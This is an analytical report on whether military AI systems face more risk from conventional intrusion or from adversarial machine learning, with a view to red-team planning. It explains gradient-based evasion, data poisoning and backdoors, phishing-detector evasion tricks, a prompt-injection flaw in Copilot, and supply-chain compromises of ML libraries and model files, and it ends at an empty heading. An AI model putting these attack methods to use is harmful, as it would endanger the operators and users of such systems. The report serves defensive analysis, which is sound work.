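# Cyber intrusion and adversarial machine learning as threats to military AI, and how red teams should divide their effort

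## The two kinds of attack and what is being compared

A military system is AI-enabled if at least one of its important functions depends on a trained machine-learning model. The model may pick out vehicles in drone video or steer a ground robot, and it operates alongside sensors, software, networks and people. An enemy can attack such a system in two broad ways. Conventional cyber intrusion means gaining unauthorized access to computers, accounts, networks or software supply chains by methods that would work whether or not any AI was present, such as using a stolen password. Adversarial machine learning means exploiting the way a model learns or computes, for example by altering a picture so that the model misclassifies it.

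Armed forces test their defenses with red teams, authorized groups that imitate an enemy. A cyber red team imitates intruders, and an AI red team imitates attacks on AI components. Many security practitioners and some researchers argue that real attackers reach AI systems by ordinary intrusion and rarely compute inputs that fool a model. If they are right, a red team in the US Department of Defense (DoD, also called the Department of War since September 2025) may do best to spend most of its hours on intrusion, but their claim alone doesn't establish this. The two kinds of attack also overlap more than their names suggest.

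### From the camera to the operator

Ukraine uses a system of this sort daily. Its Avengers platform finds enemy equipment in video from drones and fixed cameras. According to Ukrainian defense ministry figures reported by the defense-intelligence publisher Janes in August 2026, the platform processes more than 100,000 drone video streams a month and detects 70% of all targets in real time.

Suppose a drone films a tank. The video goes into DELTA, the battle-management system that Ukrainian units share, which supplies most of the stored footage used to train the models, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's new AI platform trains weapons on five million frames*. Someone then marks the tank in the frame and names it. Digital State, a Ukrainian government site, calls the result the world's largest manually labeled dataset of enemy hardware. Outside developers send their code to a secure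 platform and train their models there without handling the footage, a ministry official told UNITED24 Media.

Engineers then package the finished model and deliver it to wherever it will run. They often compress it first if it will run on a small computer aboard the drone, for instance by storing each of its numbers in 8 bits instead of 32. An operator sees the model's detections in VEZHA, DELTA's video module. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence puts the number of enemy targets detected at 12,000 a week in *12 000 enemy targets are detected by the Ukrainian military weekly*. New data goes back into training every day, according to UNITED24 Media's *What Can Ukraine’s Battlefield AI Do?*. The AI pipeline is this whole chain, from sensors and storage through labeling, training and packaging to the deployed model and the use of its output.

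A conventional intruder treats the pipeline as a set of computers with accounts on them, and has aims that would also make sense against a payroll system. The intruder might steal a developer's login, or plant code in a software library that the training platform installs, and then copy the footage, watch the video feeds or shut the servers down. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025), from Sandia National Laboratories in the US, lists the traditional aims as gaining access, escalating privileges, moving through networks and taking sensitive data.

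An adversarial-machine-learning attacker starts with the model. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines the field as the study of attacks that exploit the statistical, data-based nature of machine learning, and leaves attacks on the platforms a model runs on to ordinary cybersecurity. Such an attacker can cause the model to leave a tank unmarked while every server works normally.

### Evasion, poisoning and extraction

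Evasion happens after deployment. The attacker changes an input so that the model misjudges it. For example, a detector may miss a tank or mistake a decoy for one. Researchers call the change a perturbation and often compute it to be very small.

Poisoning usually happens earlier. The attacker corrupts the training data, or the model itself, so that the model later misbehaves. The crudest version is label flipping, in which someone changes "tank" to "truck" on enough of the stored frames. A backdoor is subtler, because the attacker trains the model to err only when a chosen mark appears. Smith and Ingram reproduce a 2017 demonstration in which a yellow square on a stop sign made a model report a speed limit sign. Such a model behaves normally on most other inputs, so it would probably pass a routine accuracy test. NIST notes that a backdoor attack requires control over both the training data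 and the later input. Against the drone, the attacker would have to get doctored frames into the store and later paint the mark on the tank.

Extraction is an attack on secrecy. The attacker queries a model and uses the answers to infer something about its architecture or parameters, or to build a copy that performs about as well. NIST says extraction is often a step toward other attacks, because an attacker who knows the model can mount stronger ones.

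Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows about the target. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the target, including its architecture and training data. In a black-box attack, the attacker has no inside knowledge and can at most submit inputs and read the outputs. Gray-box attacks fall in between. NIST acknowledges that white-box attacks rest on very strong assumptions, but justifies studying them as a way to test systems against the worst case.

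Black-box attackers can either probe the target with queries or train a substitute model. Recent probing techniques typically fool a classifier with fewer than 1,000 queries. With a substitute, attackers compute the attack on their own model and then try it on the real target, since different models often make the same mistakes. Probing looks hard against the drone because the enemy can't normally see the detector's outputs. Training a substitute requires no access to the detector, and Russia has plenty of pictures of its own tanks to use as training data.

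### What it means to compute gradients

Much of the dispute turns on whether real attackers "compute gradients". The model case is the fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L)

Here x is the original picture, written as a list of pixel values, and x′ is the altered picture. The loss, L(θ, x, y), measures how wrong the model's answer is, given the model's parameters θ, the picture x and the correct label y. The symbol ∇ stands for the gradient, taken here with respect to x. It has one number for each pixel value, which gives how fast the loss would rise if that value went up slightly. The sign function keeps only whether each of these numbers is positive or negative. The step size, ε (epsilon), is the most that any pixel value may change.

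The attacker starts with the picture of the tank and the label "tank" and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel values, which takes one backward pass through the network. Training uses the same kind of calculation, but it adjusts θ to lower the loss, whereas the attacker adjusts the picture to raise it. The attacker adds ε to every pixel value whose gradient is positive and subtracts ε from every one whose gradient is negative. To get one particular wrong answer, the attacker replaces y with that label and subtracts the step instead of adding it.

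In the best-known result, a classifier labels a photograph of a panda "gibbon" after a change too slight to notice. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), a survey, reprints the example. Goodfellow and colleagues set ε, the size of the change to each pixel value, to 0.007, which on that network's scale is the smallest step an 8-bit image can record.

Their explanation of why such a small change matters is mostly arithmetic. Suppose a model multiplies each of n pixel values by a weight and adds up the products. If the attacker shifts every value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the total moves by εmn, where m is the average size of the weights. The total therefore moves further as the number of pixels grows, even though the change to each pixel stays tiny. As an invented example, a color picture of 640 by 640 pixels holds about 1.2 million values,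 so with ε at 0.007 and every weight of size 0.001, the total moves by 8.6. Random noise of the same strength would typically move it by about 0.008, because the positive and negative changes mostly cancel. The attacker uses the gradient to find the right direction for each pixel.

Deep networks are not linear in this way, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are close enough, and the experiments supported this. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, an ε of 0.25 made one network misclassify 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. Training that kind of network on such examples cut the error rate to 17.9%. The attack is fairly weak. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) describes it as designed for speed rather than for the smallest possible change, and reports that a version with several smaller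 steps does better.

To use the formula as written, an attacker needs either θ or a substitute model whose gradients point roughly the same way, and also the ability to set pixel values after the camera has formed the picture. A researcher in a laboratory has both. An enemy trying to fool the drone can set pixel values only by tampering with the system. Otherwise, the enemy must change the tank itself, with paint or a printed patch.

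### Vector and effect

Intrusion and adversarial machine learning overlap. NIST lists control of the training data, the model's parameters and the source code among the capabilities an adversarial-machine-learning attacker may have. On a closed military network, breaking in is one obvious way to gain that control.

Nathaniel Bastian manages SABER, a program to build a model AI red team, at DARPA, the DoD's advanced research agency. In *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, Bastian (2025) classifies attacks by their vector, which is the route by which an attacker delivers them, and their effect, which is what they do to the system. The vector and the effect can each belong to AI or to cyber and electronic warfare (EW). EW is the use of radio and other electromagnetic energy as a weapon.

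| | Vector: cyber or EW | Vector: AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Effect: AI** | Cyber/EW attacks on AI-enabled systems | AI-informed attacks on AI-enabled systems |
| **Effect: cyber or EW** | Traditional cyber/EW attacks | AI-assisted cyber/EW attacks |

SABER covers only the top row. Breaking in to wipe the drone system's servers belongs at bottom left. Fixing a patch computed from gradients to a tank belongs at top right. Breaking into the footage store to flip the labels belongs at top left, because the route is a break-in and the result is poisoning. Bastian also marks eight points of attack on an example pipeline, including staging scenes to mislead a model in training, entering the database, altering the model directly, and placing an adversarial patch in the field. Some of these attacks require a break-in, while others require only physical changes to a scene.

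The top-left box also includes stranger attacks than flipping labels. In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) attacked the memory of a graphics processor, the type of chip on which most models run, without computing any perturbation of the input images. Flipping a single bit in each of five image classifiers cut accuracy by 56 to 80%. The bit was in the exponent of one of the model's stored numbers, so flipping it changed that number enormously. They assumed that the attacker could already run programs on the same processor and that error-correcting memory was switched off, which is plausible in a shared cloud but much less so aboard a drone.

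Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Impacts of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Object Detection*, studied a form of electronic warfare. An attacker injects electromagnetic interference into the camera hardware, which makes the images noisy or incomplete and causes the object detector to make errors. The attack uses neither stolen passwords nor gradients.

The right-hand column of the scheme is less satisfactory because "AI" as a vector seems to mean different things in its two rows. In the top row, it means a technique aimed at a model. In the bottom row, it seems to mean the attacker's tool, such as a language model that helps automate a hack. Prompt injection, which means placing instructions in text that a language model reads so that it follows the attacker instead of its user, does not fit this column well. Smith and Ingram mention a flaw in Microsoft 365's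 Copilot assistant that could have let an attacker extract data through the documents that guide the model's answers. Such an attack goes through the model but results in an ordinary data breach, so a red team that tested only for AI effects would not test for it.

Attackers have no reason to keep to these categories. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) argues that they exploit the weakest link, whether or not it involves AI. But the categories affect how analysts count incidents. An analyst who sorts by vector would count the break-in that ends in flipped labels as an intrusion, while one who sorts by effect would count it as adversarial machine learning, so the two can report opposite trends from the same incidents.

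### More frequent, more harmful, or more worth testing

Someone who calls intrusion the bigger threat may mean that it is more frequent. Incident records are direct evidence of frequency, as long as everyone classifies the incidents the same way. Smith and Ingram say that cyber attacks on the AI part of a system are often more practical than mathematical ones, provided the attacker already has cyber access. On a well-isolated network, cyber attacks could be the less practical kind. Frequency also depends on the defense. If attackers take the easiest path, securing the accounts will lead some of them to attack the model instead.

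The claim may instead be about expected harm, which is the probability of an attack multiplied by the damage it does. Suppose stolen logins lead to ten incidents a year, each causing a day's delay, while one successful evasion in five years lets an armored column pass unseen. Intrusion is far more frequent in this example, but evasion may well do more harm. Nobody has good numbers for real systems. On its *SABER* page, DARPA describes the operational security risks of AI-enabled battlefield systems as largely unknown.

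A test planner instead needs to know which kind of attack to spend the next hour testing. The better choice is the one where that hour would remove more expected harm. That depends on the chance of finding something new, whether anyone can then fix it, and how much damage the fix prevents. After 500 hours on the network, testers may find very little there in the next hour, even if intrusion remains the larger threat, but they may find a good deal in their first hour on the model. Sinha and colleagues draw on a review of 69 papers about cyber red teams, none of which recorded a team exploiting an AI component. Published papers are a rough guide to what working teams do, but this is a wide gap in the literature.

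The same paper gives a reason to expect less from hours spent testing the model. Many AI flaws have no known fix, and image classifiers remain vulnerable to adversarial examples after more than a decade of study. A tester who finds a misconfigured server can often get it fixed that afternoon, but one who finds that a printed patch hides a tank from the detector may have no fix to offer the engineers. A commander who knows about the patch can still assign a second sensor, or a person, to watch the same stretch of road.

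## Reading the record of attacks on deployed AI

At a research seminar on the security of machine learning in July 2022, people from industry repeatedly told academics that real attackers guess. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) tried to find out whether this was true. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) had already called it unclear how the standard research threat model, which scores a network on altered test images, applies to models in real use. Four of the six people who wrote the 2022 paper worked in industry and had access to data from detectors under daily attack.

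They began with the AI Incident Database, a public collection that held more than 1,600 reports of AI failures in August 2022. A search for "evasion" returned 2 results and one for "adversarial machine learning" returned 6, and they found no incident they could trace to the use of gradients. This is weak evidence, because a reporter who writes about a fooled camera may use neither phrase and usually can't know how the attacker devised the trick.

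### Uncertain pages from a phishing detector

So they asked a cybersecurity company for data from a working product. Its detector runs several image classifiers on a screenshot of a web page, including one that recognizes logos and one that finds login forms, and combines them into a score for how likely the page is to be phishing. If the score is clear, the decision is automatic, and if it is uncertain, the page goes to human analysts.

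In July 2022, the detector processed hundreds of thousands of web pages and gave uncertain results for 9,174 of them. Two researchers, focusing on the 40 domains that phishers imitated most, checked whether each screenshot could be an adversarial example. They stopped when they had 100 candidates, after about 4,600 screenshots. The pages they discarded were unlike anything in the training data, often for innocent reasons such as a brand's new logo.

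The 100 candidates used old, simple tricks. Phishers changed the style of the company's name in 25 of them and left the name out in 16. The logo was blurry in 23 and cropped in 20. Other pages stretched the logo, put a pattern behind it or wrote "Passwrd" for "Password". Some pages used several tricks, so the counts for all the tricks add up to more than 100. Phishers have blurred and cropped images for decades to defeat text-recognition software.

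Apruzzese and colleagues concluded that gradient computations were unlikely to lie behind these pages, but admitted that they couldn't be certain. A screenshot doesn't show how someone designed the page, so the only sure way to find out would be to ask the phisher. Their selection of pages also made computed attacks harder to find. A computed change can leave a model very confident in its wrong answer, as Goodfellow and colleagues found with digits. A phishing page that fooled the detector that thoroughly would have scored as legitimate and never reached the analysts, so the pages marked uncertain are probably mostly attacks that only partly worked. Even if a perfect forensic test found no computed pages among 100, the true share could still be about 3%.

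For a red team, it matters more that nobody broke into anything. Blurring a logo so that a classifier misjudges it is evasion, whether or not the attacker computed the blur. MITRE, a US nonprofit, classifies it as evasion in ATLAS, its public catalog of attacks on AI systems. According to PromptRiskDB's *Attempted Evasion of ML Phishing Webpage Detection System*, which copies the ATLAS entry, the tricks got past the model that compares pages visually, but other parts of the product caught the pages. The phishing study therefore supports the claim that attackers use simple methods, but not the claim that they prefer intrusion, because all of the paper's case studies are about evasion. Intrusion appears only in the introduction, in a remark that red teams testing AI systems often get in through ordinary security gaps.

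Simple evasion has since turned up in much larger numbers. In July 2026, researchers at the security firm Barracuda reported more than a million phishing emails that used hidden, harmless text to get past filters, some of them AI-based, according to the OECD's *Over One Million Phishing Emails Evade AI Security via Text Salting* (2026). The figure is Barracuda's own. The OECD's incident monitor records all of these emails as a single entry, so a comparison of evasion with intrusion would give very different results depending on whether it counted entries or emails.

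### Layers in front of the model

Researchers often assume that an attacker can send a model as many inputs as needed and read every answer. Facebook's defenses against spam, which Apruzzese and colleagues describe in some detail, leave much less room. A spammer who wants to post a pornographic picture with a link has to get through four layers:

1. The automation layer looks for scripts and bots, and so blocks the rapid, repeated queries that probing attacks depend on.
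2. The access layer checks whether the spammer came by the account or access token legitimately.
3. The activity layer looks at behavior, such as how fast an account acts and how it deals with other accounts.
4. The application layer examines the picture and text themselves, partly with the deep-learning classifiers that research papers usually attack.

A blocked spammer doesn't learn which layer was responsible, and the same post can get different responses at different times. Gmail also uses layered defenses, combining a reputation system, a large linear classifier and a deep-learning classifier, according to *Attacks against machine learning*.

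Not all of this carries over to a drone looking for tanks. Facebook can put three layers in front of its content classifiers because spammers must come in through accounts, whereas a tank reaches the detector just by being in the camera's view. The military system's other safeguards, an operator or a second sensor, mostly come after the model. The lack of feedback does carry over, since an enemy who isn't hit can seldom tell whether the detector missed the tank or the operator chose better targets.

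### A contest won with 320 queries

In 2021 the security company CUJO AI gave contestants ten phishing pages and seven detectors. They had to edit each page's code so that it still looked the same in a browser but scored below 0.1 on the detectors' scale from 0 to 1. Getting one page past one detector earned a point, for a maximum of 70, and ties went to whoever had used fewer queries. The contest ran for 42 days. CUJO AI's *MLSEC 2021 Anti-phishing Evasion Track* (2021) lists nine entrants, four of whom reached 70 points, using 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries. The entrant in last place used 110,222 queries and scored 3 points.

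The winners, two scientists from Kaspersky, encoded each phishing page as a long string of letters and digits and mixed in Bible verses to make the character frequencies look natural. A short script then rebuilt the page in the visitor's browser. They had planned to copy the detectors by querying them, a standard black-box method, but gave that up when they saw the leader had needed only a few hundred queries. The third-place contestant, working alone, went down a list of popular websites until one, Adobe's home page, passed all seven detectors, and then hid the phishing pages inside it.

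Knowledge of how web pages work clearly replaced computation here, but it is less clear whether this took less effort overall. The winners avoided the standard method because the rules rewarded using few queries. Ranked by time, the third-placed contestant would have beaten both winners, finishing on day 12 rather than day 42. The fourth-placed team seems to have automated its 9,982 queries, and Apruzzese and colleagues think this probably took little human effort. CUJO AI's own testers, who knew something of the system's internals, needed about 5,000 queries.

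The task was also fairly easy for attackers. The seven detectors were versions of one model, with limits on a growing number of its input features, so a trick that beat one had a good chance of beating the next. An attacker can also add any amount of text to a web page without the browser displaying it, but a tank has no equivalent place to hide changes.

### Testing the economic argument

The argument behind these case studies is that attackers take the easiest route to what they want. They want something beyond a wrong label, such as money or an account, and simple tricks and stolen passwords take less effort than computed perturbations. Defenders should therefore focus on the tricks and passwords. Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, made a similar argument on Twitter in July 2022, writing that attackers already had plenty of more common ways past the detectors,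 so "why prioritize this one?"

The premise about goals also holds for armies. An enemy commander wants the column to arrive, whether or not a detector makes an error along the way. If smoke is enough to get it there, the commander doesn't need a gradient-based attack on the detector.

The assumption that attackers choose whichever method takes the fewest resources fits criminals better than states. A phisher stopped by one bank's filter can target another bank's customers, but a commander can't choose a different army to fight and will spend far more to beat this one. A state can also fund several methods at once and decide later which to use. Any comparison of methods must also count what the attacker loses when one fails. A phisher loses almost nothing when a filter catches one page in a thousand, while a method that hides a military column nine times out of ten may be too unreliable to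 use, however few resources it takes.

Computed attacks are also unlikely to cost more. Berlin wrote in the same exchange that the optimization "is not the expensive part" and that the money goes into engineering a tool that can produce many varied attacks with no obvious common mark. Language models probably make some of that engineering cheaper, and the OECD entry on the million emails describes attackers using them to scale up their campaigns. An automated search also doesn't need gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) notes that a real attacker might try random changes and keep whichever work best, which is the same kind of attack with a less efficient search.

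Academic papers give little help in comparing the money and effort that computed and simple attacks take. Apruzzese and colleagues found 88 papers on adversarial machine learning among the 1,549 that the four leading security conferences published from 2019 to 2021. Only three of the 88 gave their expenses in dollars, and none measured human effort. The attack papers counted queries instead, a measure that would have ranked six weeks of work by two people in the phishing contest as less effort than 12 days by one. Moreover, 63% of the 88 ran their evaluations on images, while only 5% dealt with malware, phishing or intrusion detection and only 20% experimented on real systems.

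### What practitioners report

Practitioners have shown little concern about adversarial machine learning, according to surveys reviewed by Apruzzese and colleagues. In a 2020 survey of 28 companies, most participants didn't know how to respond to such attacks, and they worried mainly about poisoning. When Kathrin Grosse and others asked practitioners about defenses in 2022, the general reply was "Why do so?" In 2020 the consultancy Gartner had predicted that 30% of cyberattacks would involve poisoning, model theft or adversarial examples by 2022. The 2 and 6 search results from the incident database don't fit that prediction well. But these surveys measure what people have noticed, and a company that can't detect evasion will have little reason to worry about it.

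Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) later asked instead about exposure in a survey for *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*. They put 43 questions to people who build or run AI systems, including whether outsiders can reach the training data, the model, its inputs or its outputs. They recruited through social media, online communities and personal contacts, and between April and July 2023, 271 people responded anonymously, 201 of them in full. The answers show how many respondents' systems meet the basic conditions for each attack.

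| Attack | What an outsider must be able to reach | Share of respondents |
|---|---|---|
| White-box evasion | The model and its inputs | 4.1% |
| Black-box evasion | The inputs, without the model | 34.6% |
| Extraction by querying | The inputs and the outputs | 35.3% |
| Backdoor | The training data and the inputs | 4.7% |

Grosse and colleagues conclude that all the attacks they studied are possible in practice but that researchers are too generous to the attacker. For example, black-box evasion papers typically need 100 to 1,000 queries, and only 4.8% of respondents set a limit in that range. The mismatch is smaller than this figure suggests, because an attack that needs 1,000 queries also works wherever the limit is higher, and about 24% of respondents allowed more than that or set no limit. However, 36.5% allowed no queries.

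The reported margin of error is about 6 percentage points, which treats volunteers from Slack groups and LinkedIn as a random sample. The answers are also self-reported and cover only channels the respondents know of, so the real exposure may be higher. For a defense planner, the larger gap is that the survey doesn't count break-ins. A thief who copies the model file from a developer's server turns a black-box target into a white-box one, so the 4.1% covers only systems that were open without a theft. Nearly half of the respondents (48.1%) took models from third parties and trained them further, which gives an attacker a chance to plant a backdoor before the model arrives.

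### The "real-world" cases in MITRE ATLAS

Catalogs such as ATLAS seem like a better source, since each entry describes a particular attack. In *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023) checked how many of the ATLAS case studies deserved the label "real-world". They dropped cases for which they could find no other detailed source and cases in which people did all the work by hand. After adding some well-known research attacks that others had described as practical, they had eight cases.

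| Target | What happened |
|---|---|
| Cylance antivirus | Security researchers added strings from the product's whitelist to malware, which then passed |
| Proofpoint spam filter | Security researchers built a copy of the model from data in email headers and used it to design evasive emails |
| Translation service | Academics copied a model by querying it |
| Face recognition | Academics wore a printed patch on a hat |
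| Speaker verification | Academics played a computed sound while speaking |
| Face recognition company | A badly configured web service exposed training data and code |
| Google Search | Google accused Microsoft's Bing of copying its results, which Microsoft denied |
| Chinese tax office | Criminals used stolen photos and deepfakes to pass a face check and obtained $77 million |

Only the tax fraud was plainly a crime with a victim and a loss. The criminals used AI as a tool, and Raff and colleagues suggest stopping them by taking fingerprints, or by registering people in person and giving them a cryptographic key, neither of which requires changing the model. The researchers also looked for cases of poisoning by an attacker with little or partial knowledge of the system and found none.

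This is a useful reply to anyone who cites ATLAS as proof that adversarial attacks are common. It is weaker evidence about what real attackers do, because one of the selection rules excludes attacks done by hand. That rule excluded Tay, the Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users taught to post racist tweets, and it would also exclude the hand-altered logos in the phishing study. If attackers mostly rely on guesswork, the rule would leave few real attackers on the list.

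Raff and colleagues also worked out when hardening a model against perturbations is worthwhile, given that it usually makes the model less accurate on ordinary inputs. Let A be the ordinary model's accuracy, p the share of inputs that are attacks, and z the accuracy lost through hardening. They assume that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds and that the hardened model errs on attacks only as often as on other inputs. If all errors are equally harmful, hardening breaks even at z = A·p. For a model that is 95% accurate, with attacks making up 1% of inputs, that is a loss of 0.95 percentage points. Because hardening usually reduces accuracy by more than that, and can take over 100 times as much computing, they advise most companies against it.

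They acknowledge that an error caused by an attacker may cost far more than an ordinary one. If it costs r times as much, the same equation gives

z = A·p·r / (1 − p + p·r)

In the example, the acceptable loss rises to 8.7 points when r is 10, and to 48 points when r is 100. For a company whose filter lets through one more spam message, r is near 1. For an army whose detector misses vehicles the enemy has chosen to hide, r is probably much larger, because those vehicles matter most. The formula overstates the benefit of hardening, since no known method makes image models as reliable under attack as it assumes. Still, the commercial advice depends on values of r and p that a defense planner has no reason to adopt.

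In the version published in 2025, Raff and colleagues say that their ratings of each attack apply to the average company. They treat governments as a special case because their adversaries are "literal nation-states with enormous resources" that can pursue many kinds of attack at once. They also expect that if a company improves only its ordinary security, the adversarial attack will eventually become the easiest one left. They find hardening most useful after a data theft, or when attackers can take the product apart at leisure. An enemy could do that with a drone that comes down behind its lines with the model aboard.

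### Applying the record to a military system

Most of this evidence comes from criminals' attacks on companies. Phishers repeat an attack thousands of times, so a method that works soon shows up in somebody's data. A military enemy may need to hide only one military column on one night, so its method might not appear in the record before it is used.

Evasion may also leave no trace. An intruder usually leaves one, such as an odd login or a malicious file, and investigators are trained to look for it. But a tank that the detector fails to mark looks like any other miss, and by official figures Avengers already misses about three targets in ten. Suppose 1,000 tanks pass the cameras and the detector misses 300. If the enemy had painted 20 of the tanks with a pattern that always works, the misses would rise to about 314, because the detector would otherwise have found about 14 of those 20. Nobody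 knows how many tanks actually pass, but even an analyst who did could not tell this increase from chance, which typically moves the total by about 14 in either direction.

Secrecy also keeps attacks out of the public record. An army that discovered such a pattern would have good reason to classify the finding, since publishing it would tell the enemy that the pattern worked. The enemy would keep quiet too. Military intrusions are kept secret for similar reasons, so secrecy alone doesn't tilt the record toward one kind of attack. The record tilts toward intrusions because evasion is harder to notice.

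States may also save their best methods for a war. A pattern computed against a particular detector loses much of its value once the defenders have photographed it and retrained the model, so using it in peacetime would waste it. But this argument can explain almost any absence of evidence, and it fits some enemies better than others. Russia has little reason to wait, because it is already fighting an army that relies on such detectors. If Russian units use computed patterns and the public hasn't heard of it, secrecy and the difficulty of noticing the patterns are better explanations.

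A planner can roughly estimate how much the lack of public cases should lower the perceived threat. If there is a 30% chance that the enemy has a working attack method, and a 90% chance that such a method would leave no public trace, then finding no public case should lower the 30% only to about 28%. A lack of public cases in phishing is stronger evidence, because security companies examine thousands of phishing pages and have a commercial interest in reporting anything new.

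Apruzzese and colleagues are more careful than their title suggests. On one of the last slides of their February 2023 talk, they ask whether real attackers compute gradients and answer, "We cannot prove it (yet)." On their poster for the same conference, they allow that attackers may already be doing so and call for work on the forensics of adversarial examples. Later papers cite the finding without adding to it. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), about software that detects network intrusions, repeats that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade such software. It gives good reasons why that would be hard, such as that outsiders can't normally query these systems, but no new observations of attackers. A planner who finds the claim in ten papers may therefore have only the evidence from one database search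 and 100 screenshots.

An army can gather its own evidence without waiting for the public record to improve. It can keep the raw video of targets that its detector missed and someone else later confirmed, and check whether the misses cluster on vehicles with similar markings. A cluster wouldn't prove that anyone had computed the markings to fool the detector, but the red team would know what to test next.

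## Tracing how an intruder could reach a military AI system

Intruders leave more evidence than people who fool a detector, and there are documented break-ins or security flaws at nearly every stage of the AI pipeline. Smith and Ingram's Sandia survey sorts the targets into models, data, software infrastructure, run-time environments and hardware. A red team would want to split software infrastructure further, since accounts, libraries and build systems fail in different ways. Most of the known victims are companies and software developers, so how useful the same access would be in a military system is partly guesswork.

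### Data stores and labeling

Intruders often reach a data store through a careless setting or a stolen login. Smith and Ingram point out that labeling adds more ways in because it relies on outside data, third-party tools and human annotators. The best military example is a multiyear assessment of the networks that support Air Force research and development at one complex, which the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E) finished in the year to September 2025. According to DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), the testers found weaknesses that exposed data and worked with the Air Force to repair them.

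If Russia copied Ukraine's store of drone footage, it could see where the drones had been filming, and the labels would show which vehicles rarely appear in the detector's training data. The footage would also help Russia train a substitute model, since it comes from the same cameras the real detector uses. An intruder with write access to the store could poison the data. Ukraine lets outside developers train models on a shared platform without handling the footage. This protects the footage from theft at a developer's office but makes the platform a more valuable target.

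### Accounts and keys

Programs identify themselves to each other with keys, long strings that work like passwords. Intruders find keys in files published by mistake, or collect them from infected computers.

LiteLLM is an open-source gateway that lets a team use AI models from several companies through one interface. In May 2026, its developers accidentally published a file containing the master key to an internal tool for running AI agents. They removed the file but never revoked the key. In October, an attacker used the key to enter the tool and take a token that controlled all of LiteLLM's code repositories, according to *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026). On October 21, the attacker released a version of LiteLLM that stole its users' credentials.

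The security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads, which may overstate the number of victims because automated systems can download a package repeatedly. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing which AI models could be reached with stolen Amazon cloud logins. By late October, no organization had publicly confirmed a breach.

In a military pipeline, an intruder with a developer's key could log in to the training platform as that developer, and the logs would show what looked like ordinary use. How much the intruder could then copy or change would depend on the key's permissions. A red team can test for this weakness with little effort by collecting keys that the organization believes it has retired and trying them.

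### Software libraries

Machine-learning projects install many packages written by strangers. An attacker can publish a malicious package under a familiar name or take over a genuine one.

Smith and Ingram describe an attack in late 2022 on users of PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning framework. The attacker uploaded a package called torchtriton to the Python Package Index (PyPI), the main public catalog of Python software. A component of PyTorch's nightly test version had the same name, and the standard installer gave priority to the public copy. Developers who had done nothing unusual therefore installed software that sent away their usernames, network addresses, files from their home directories, and their environment variables, which often contain the keys that programs use.

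In March 2026, attackers published malicious versions of LiteLLM itself, in a campaign that investigators later linked to the group TeamPCP. That August, two months before the second attack, Ofonagoro (2026) reported in *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* that the attackers might have obtained logins and keys from over 2,500 organizations and hundreds of thousands of automated build pipelines.

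In *Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise*, Mandava, Govindarajan and colleagues (2026), from Microsoft, traced the October malware to a hook in Python's startup process. The malware ran whenever Python started on the computer, even for a program that never used LiteLLM. Most machine-learning work uses Python, so on a military training server such code would run alongside nearly every job and could read whatever those jobs could read, probably including the footage and the finished models.

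### Downloaded model files

Several common formats for model files can hold program code that runs when someone loads the file. One is pickle, Python's standard way of saving objects. In early 2024, researchers searching Hugging Face, the best-known public site for sharing models, found more than 100 malicious models that exploited this. Researchers were still finding such models in early 2025, after safeguards had been introduced. Smith and Ingram blame a shortage of alternative formats and a community that cares more about performance than security. They don't say how many people loaded the files, so the figure counts attempted attacks, whether or not they succeeded.

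Updating the software doesn't always help. Keras, a library used with Google's TensorFlow framework, added a "safe mode" that blocks hidden code. But to stay compatible with old models, it kept loading files in the older format without this protection, so an attacker can supply a file in that format. A tester who checked only that Keras was up to date would miss this.

A defense contractor might well download a public object detector and train it further on pictures of tanks. Nearly half of the practitioners surveyed by Grosse and others had trained third-party models further. If the file held hidden code, the intruder would start on the training machine, past most of the network's defenses. Smith and Ingram advise checking digital signatures, enforcing safe loading and trying models on an isolated machine first. These precautions are aimed at hidden code, but a backdoor in the weights is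 just numbers, so the file would load without any sign of trouble.

### Build systems

A build system automatically turns source code into a finished package and often signs it so that users can check where it came from. An intruder who controls the build system can add code that reviewers of the source will not see.

In 2024, security researchers described configuration errors in TensorFlow's build system that would have let an attacker take over build machines and issue malicious releases. Smith and Ingram cite no attack that used these errors, but the October attack on LiteLLM shows what an attacker can do with such access. LiteLLM's official pipeline built and signed the malicious version, according to KIberblick's *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (2026), so anyone who checked the signature would have found it valid. Arghire (2026) reported in *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh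 Supply Chain Attack* that the attackers had used stolen access tokens both to submit and to approve the release.

The package stayed on PyPI for an hour and 44 minutes. Infected container images, which bundle a program with everything it needs to run, remained available for about another hour. They included the image marked "latest", which automated systems often fetch without anyone deciding to upgrade.

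The DoD calls its shared development environments software factories and wants them to be the default. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, found in its *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) that fewer than half of the weapon programs using modern software methods reported using one. A factory that signs model updates for a fleet of drones would be easier to guard than 20 contractors' separate systems, but an intruder inside it could reach every drone that accepts its signature. DOT&E recommends cyber assessments of software factories and their supply chains.

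### Model-serving software

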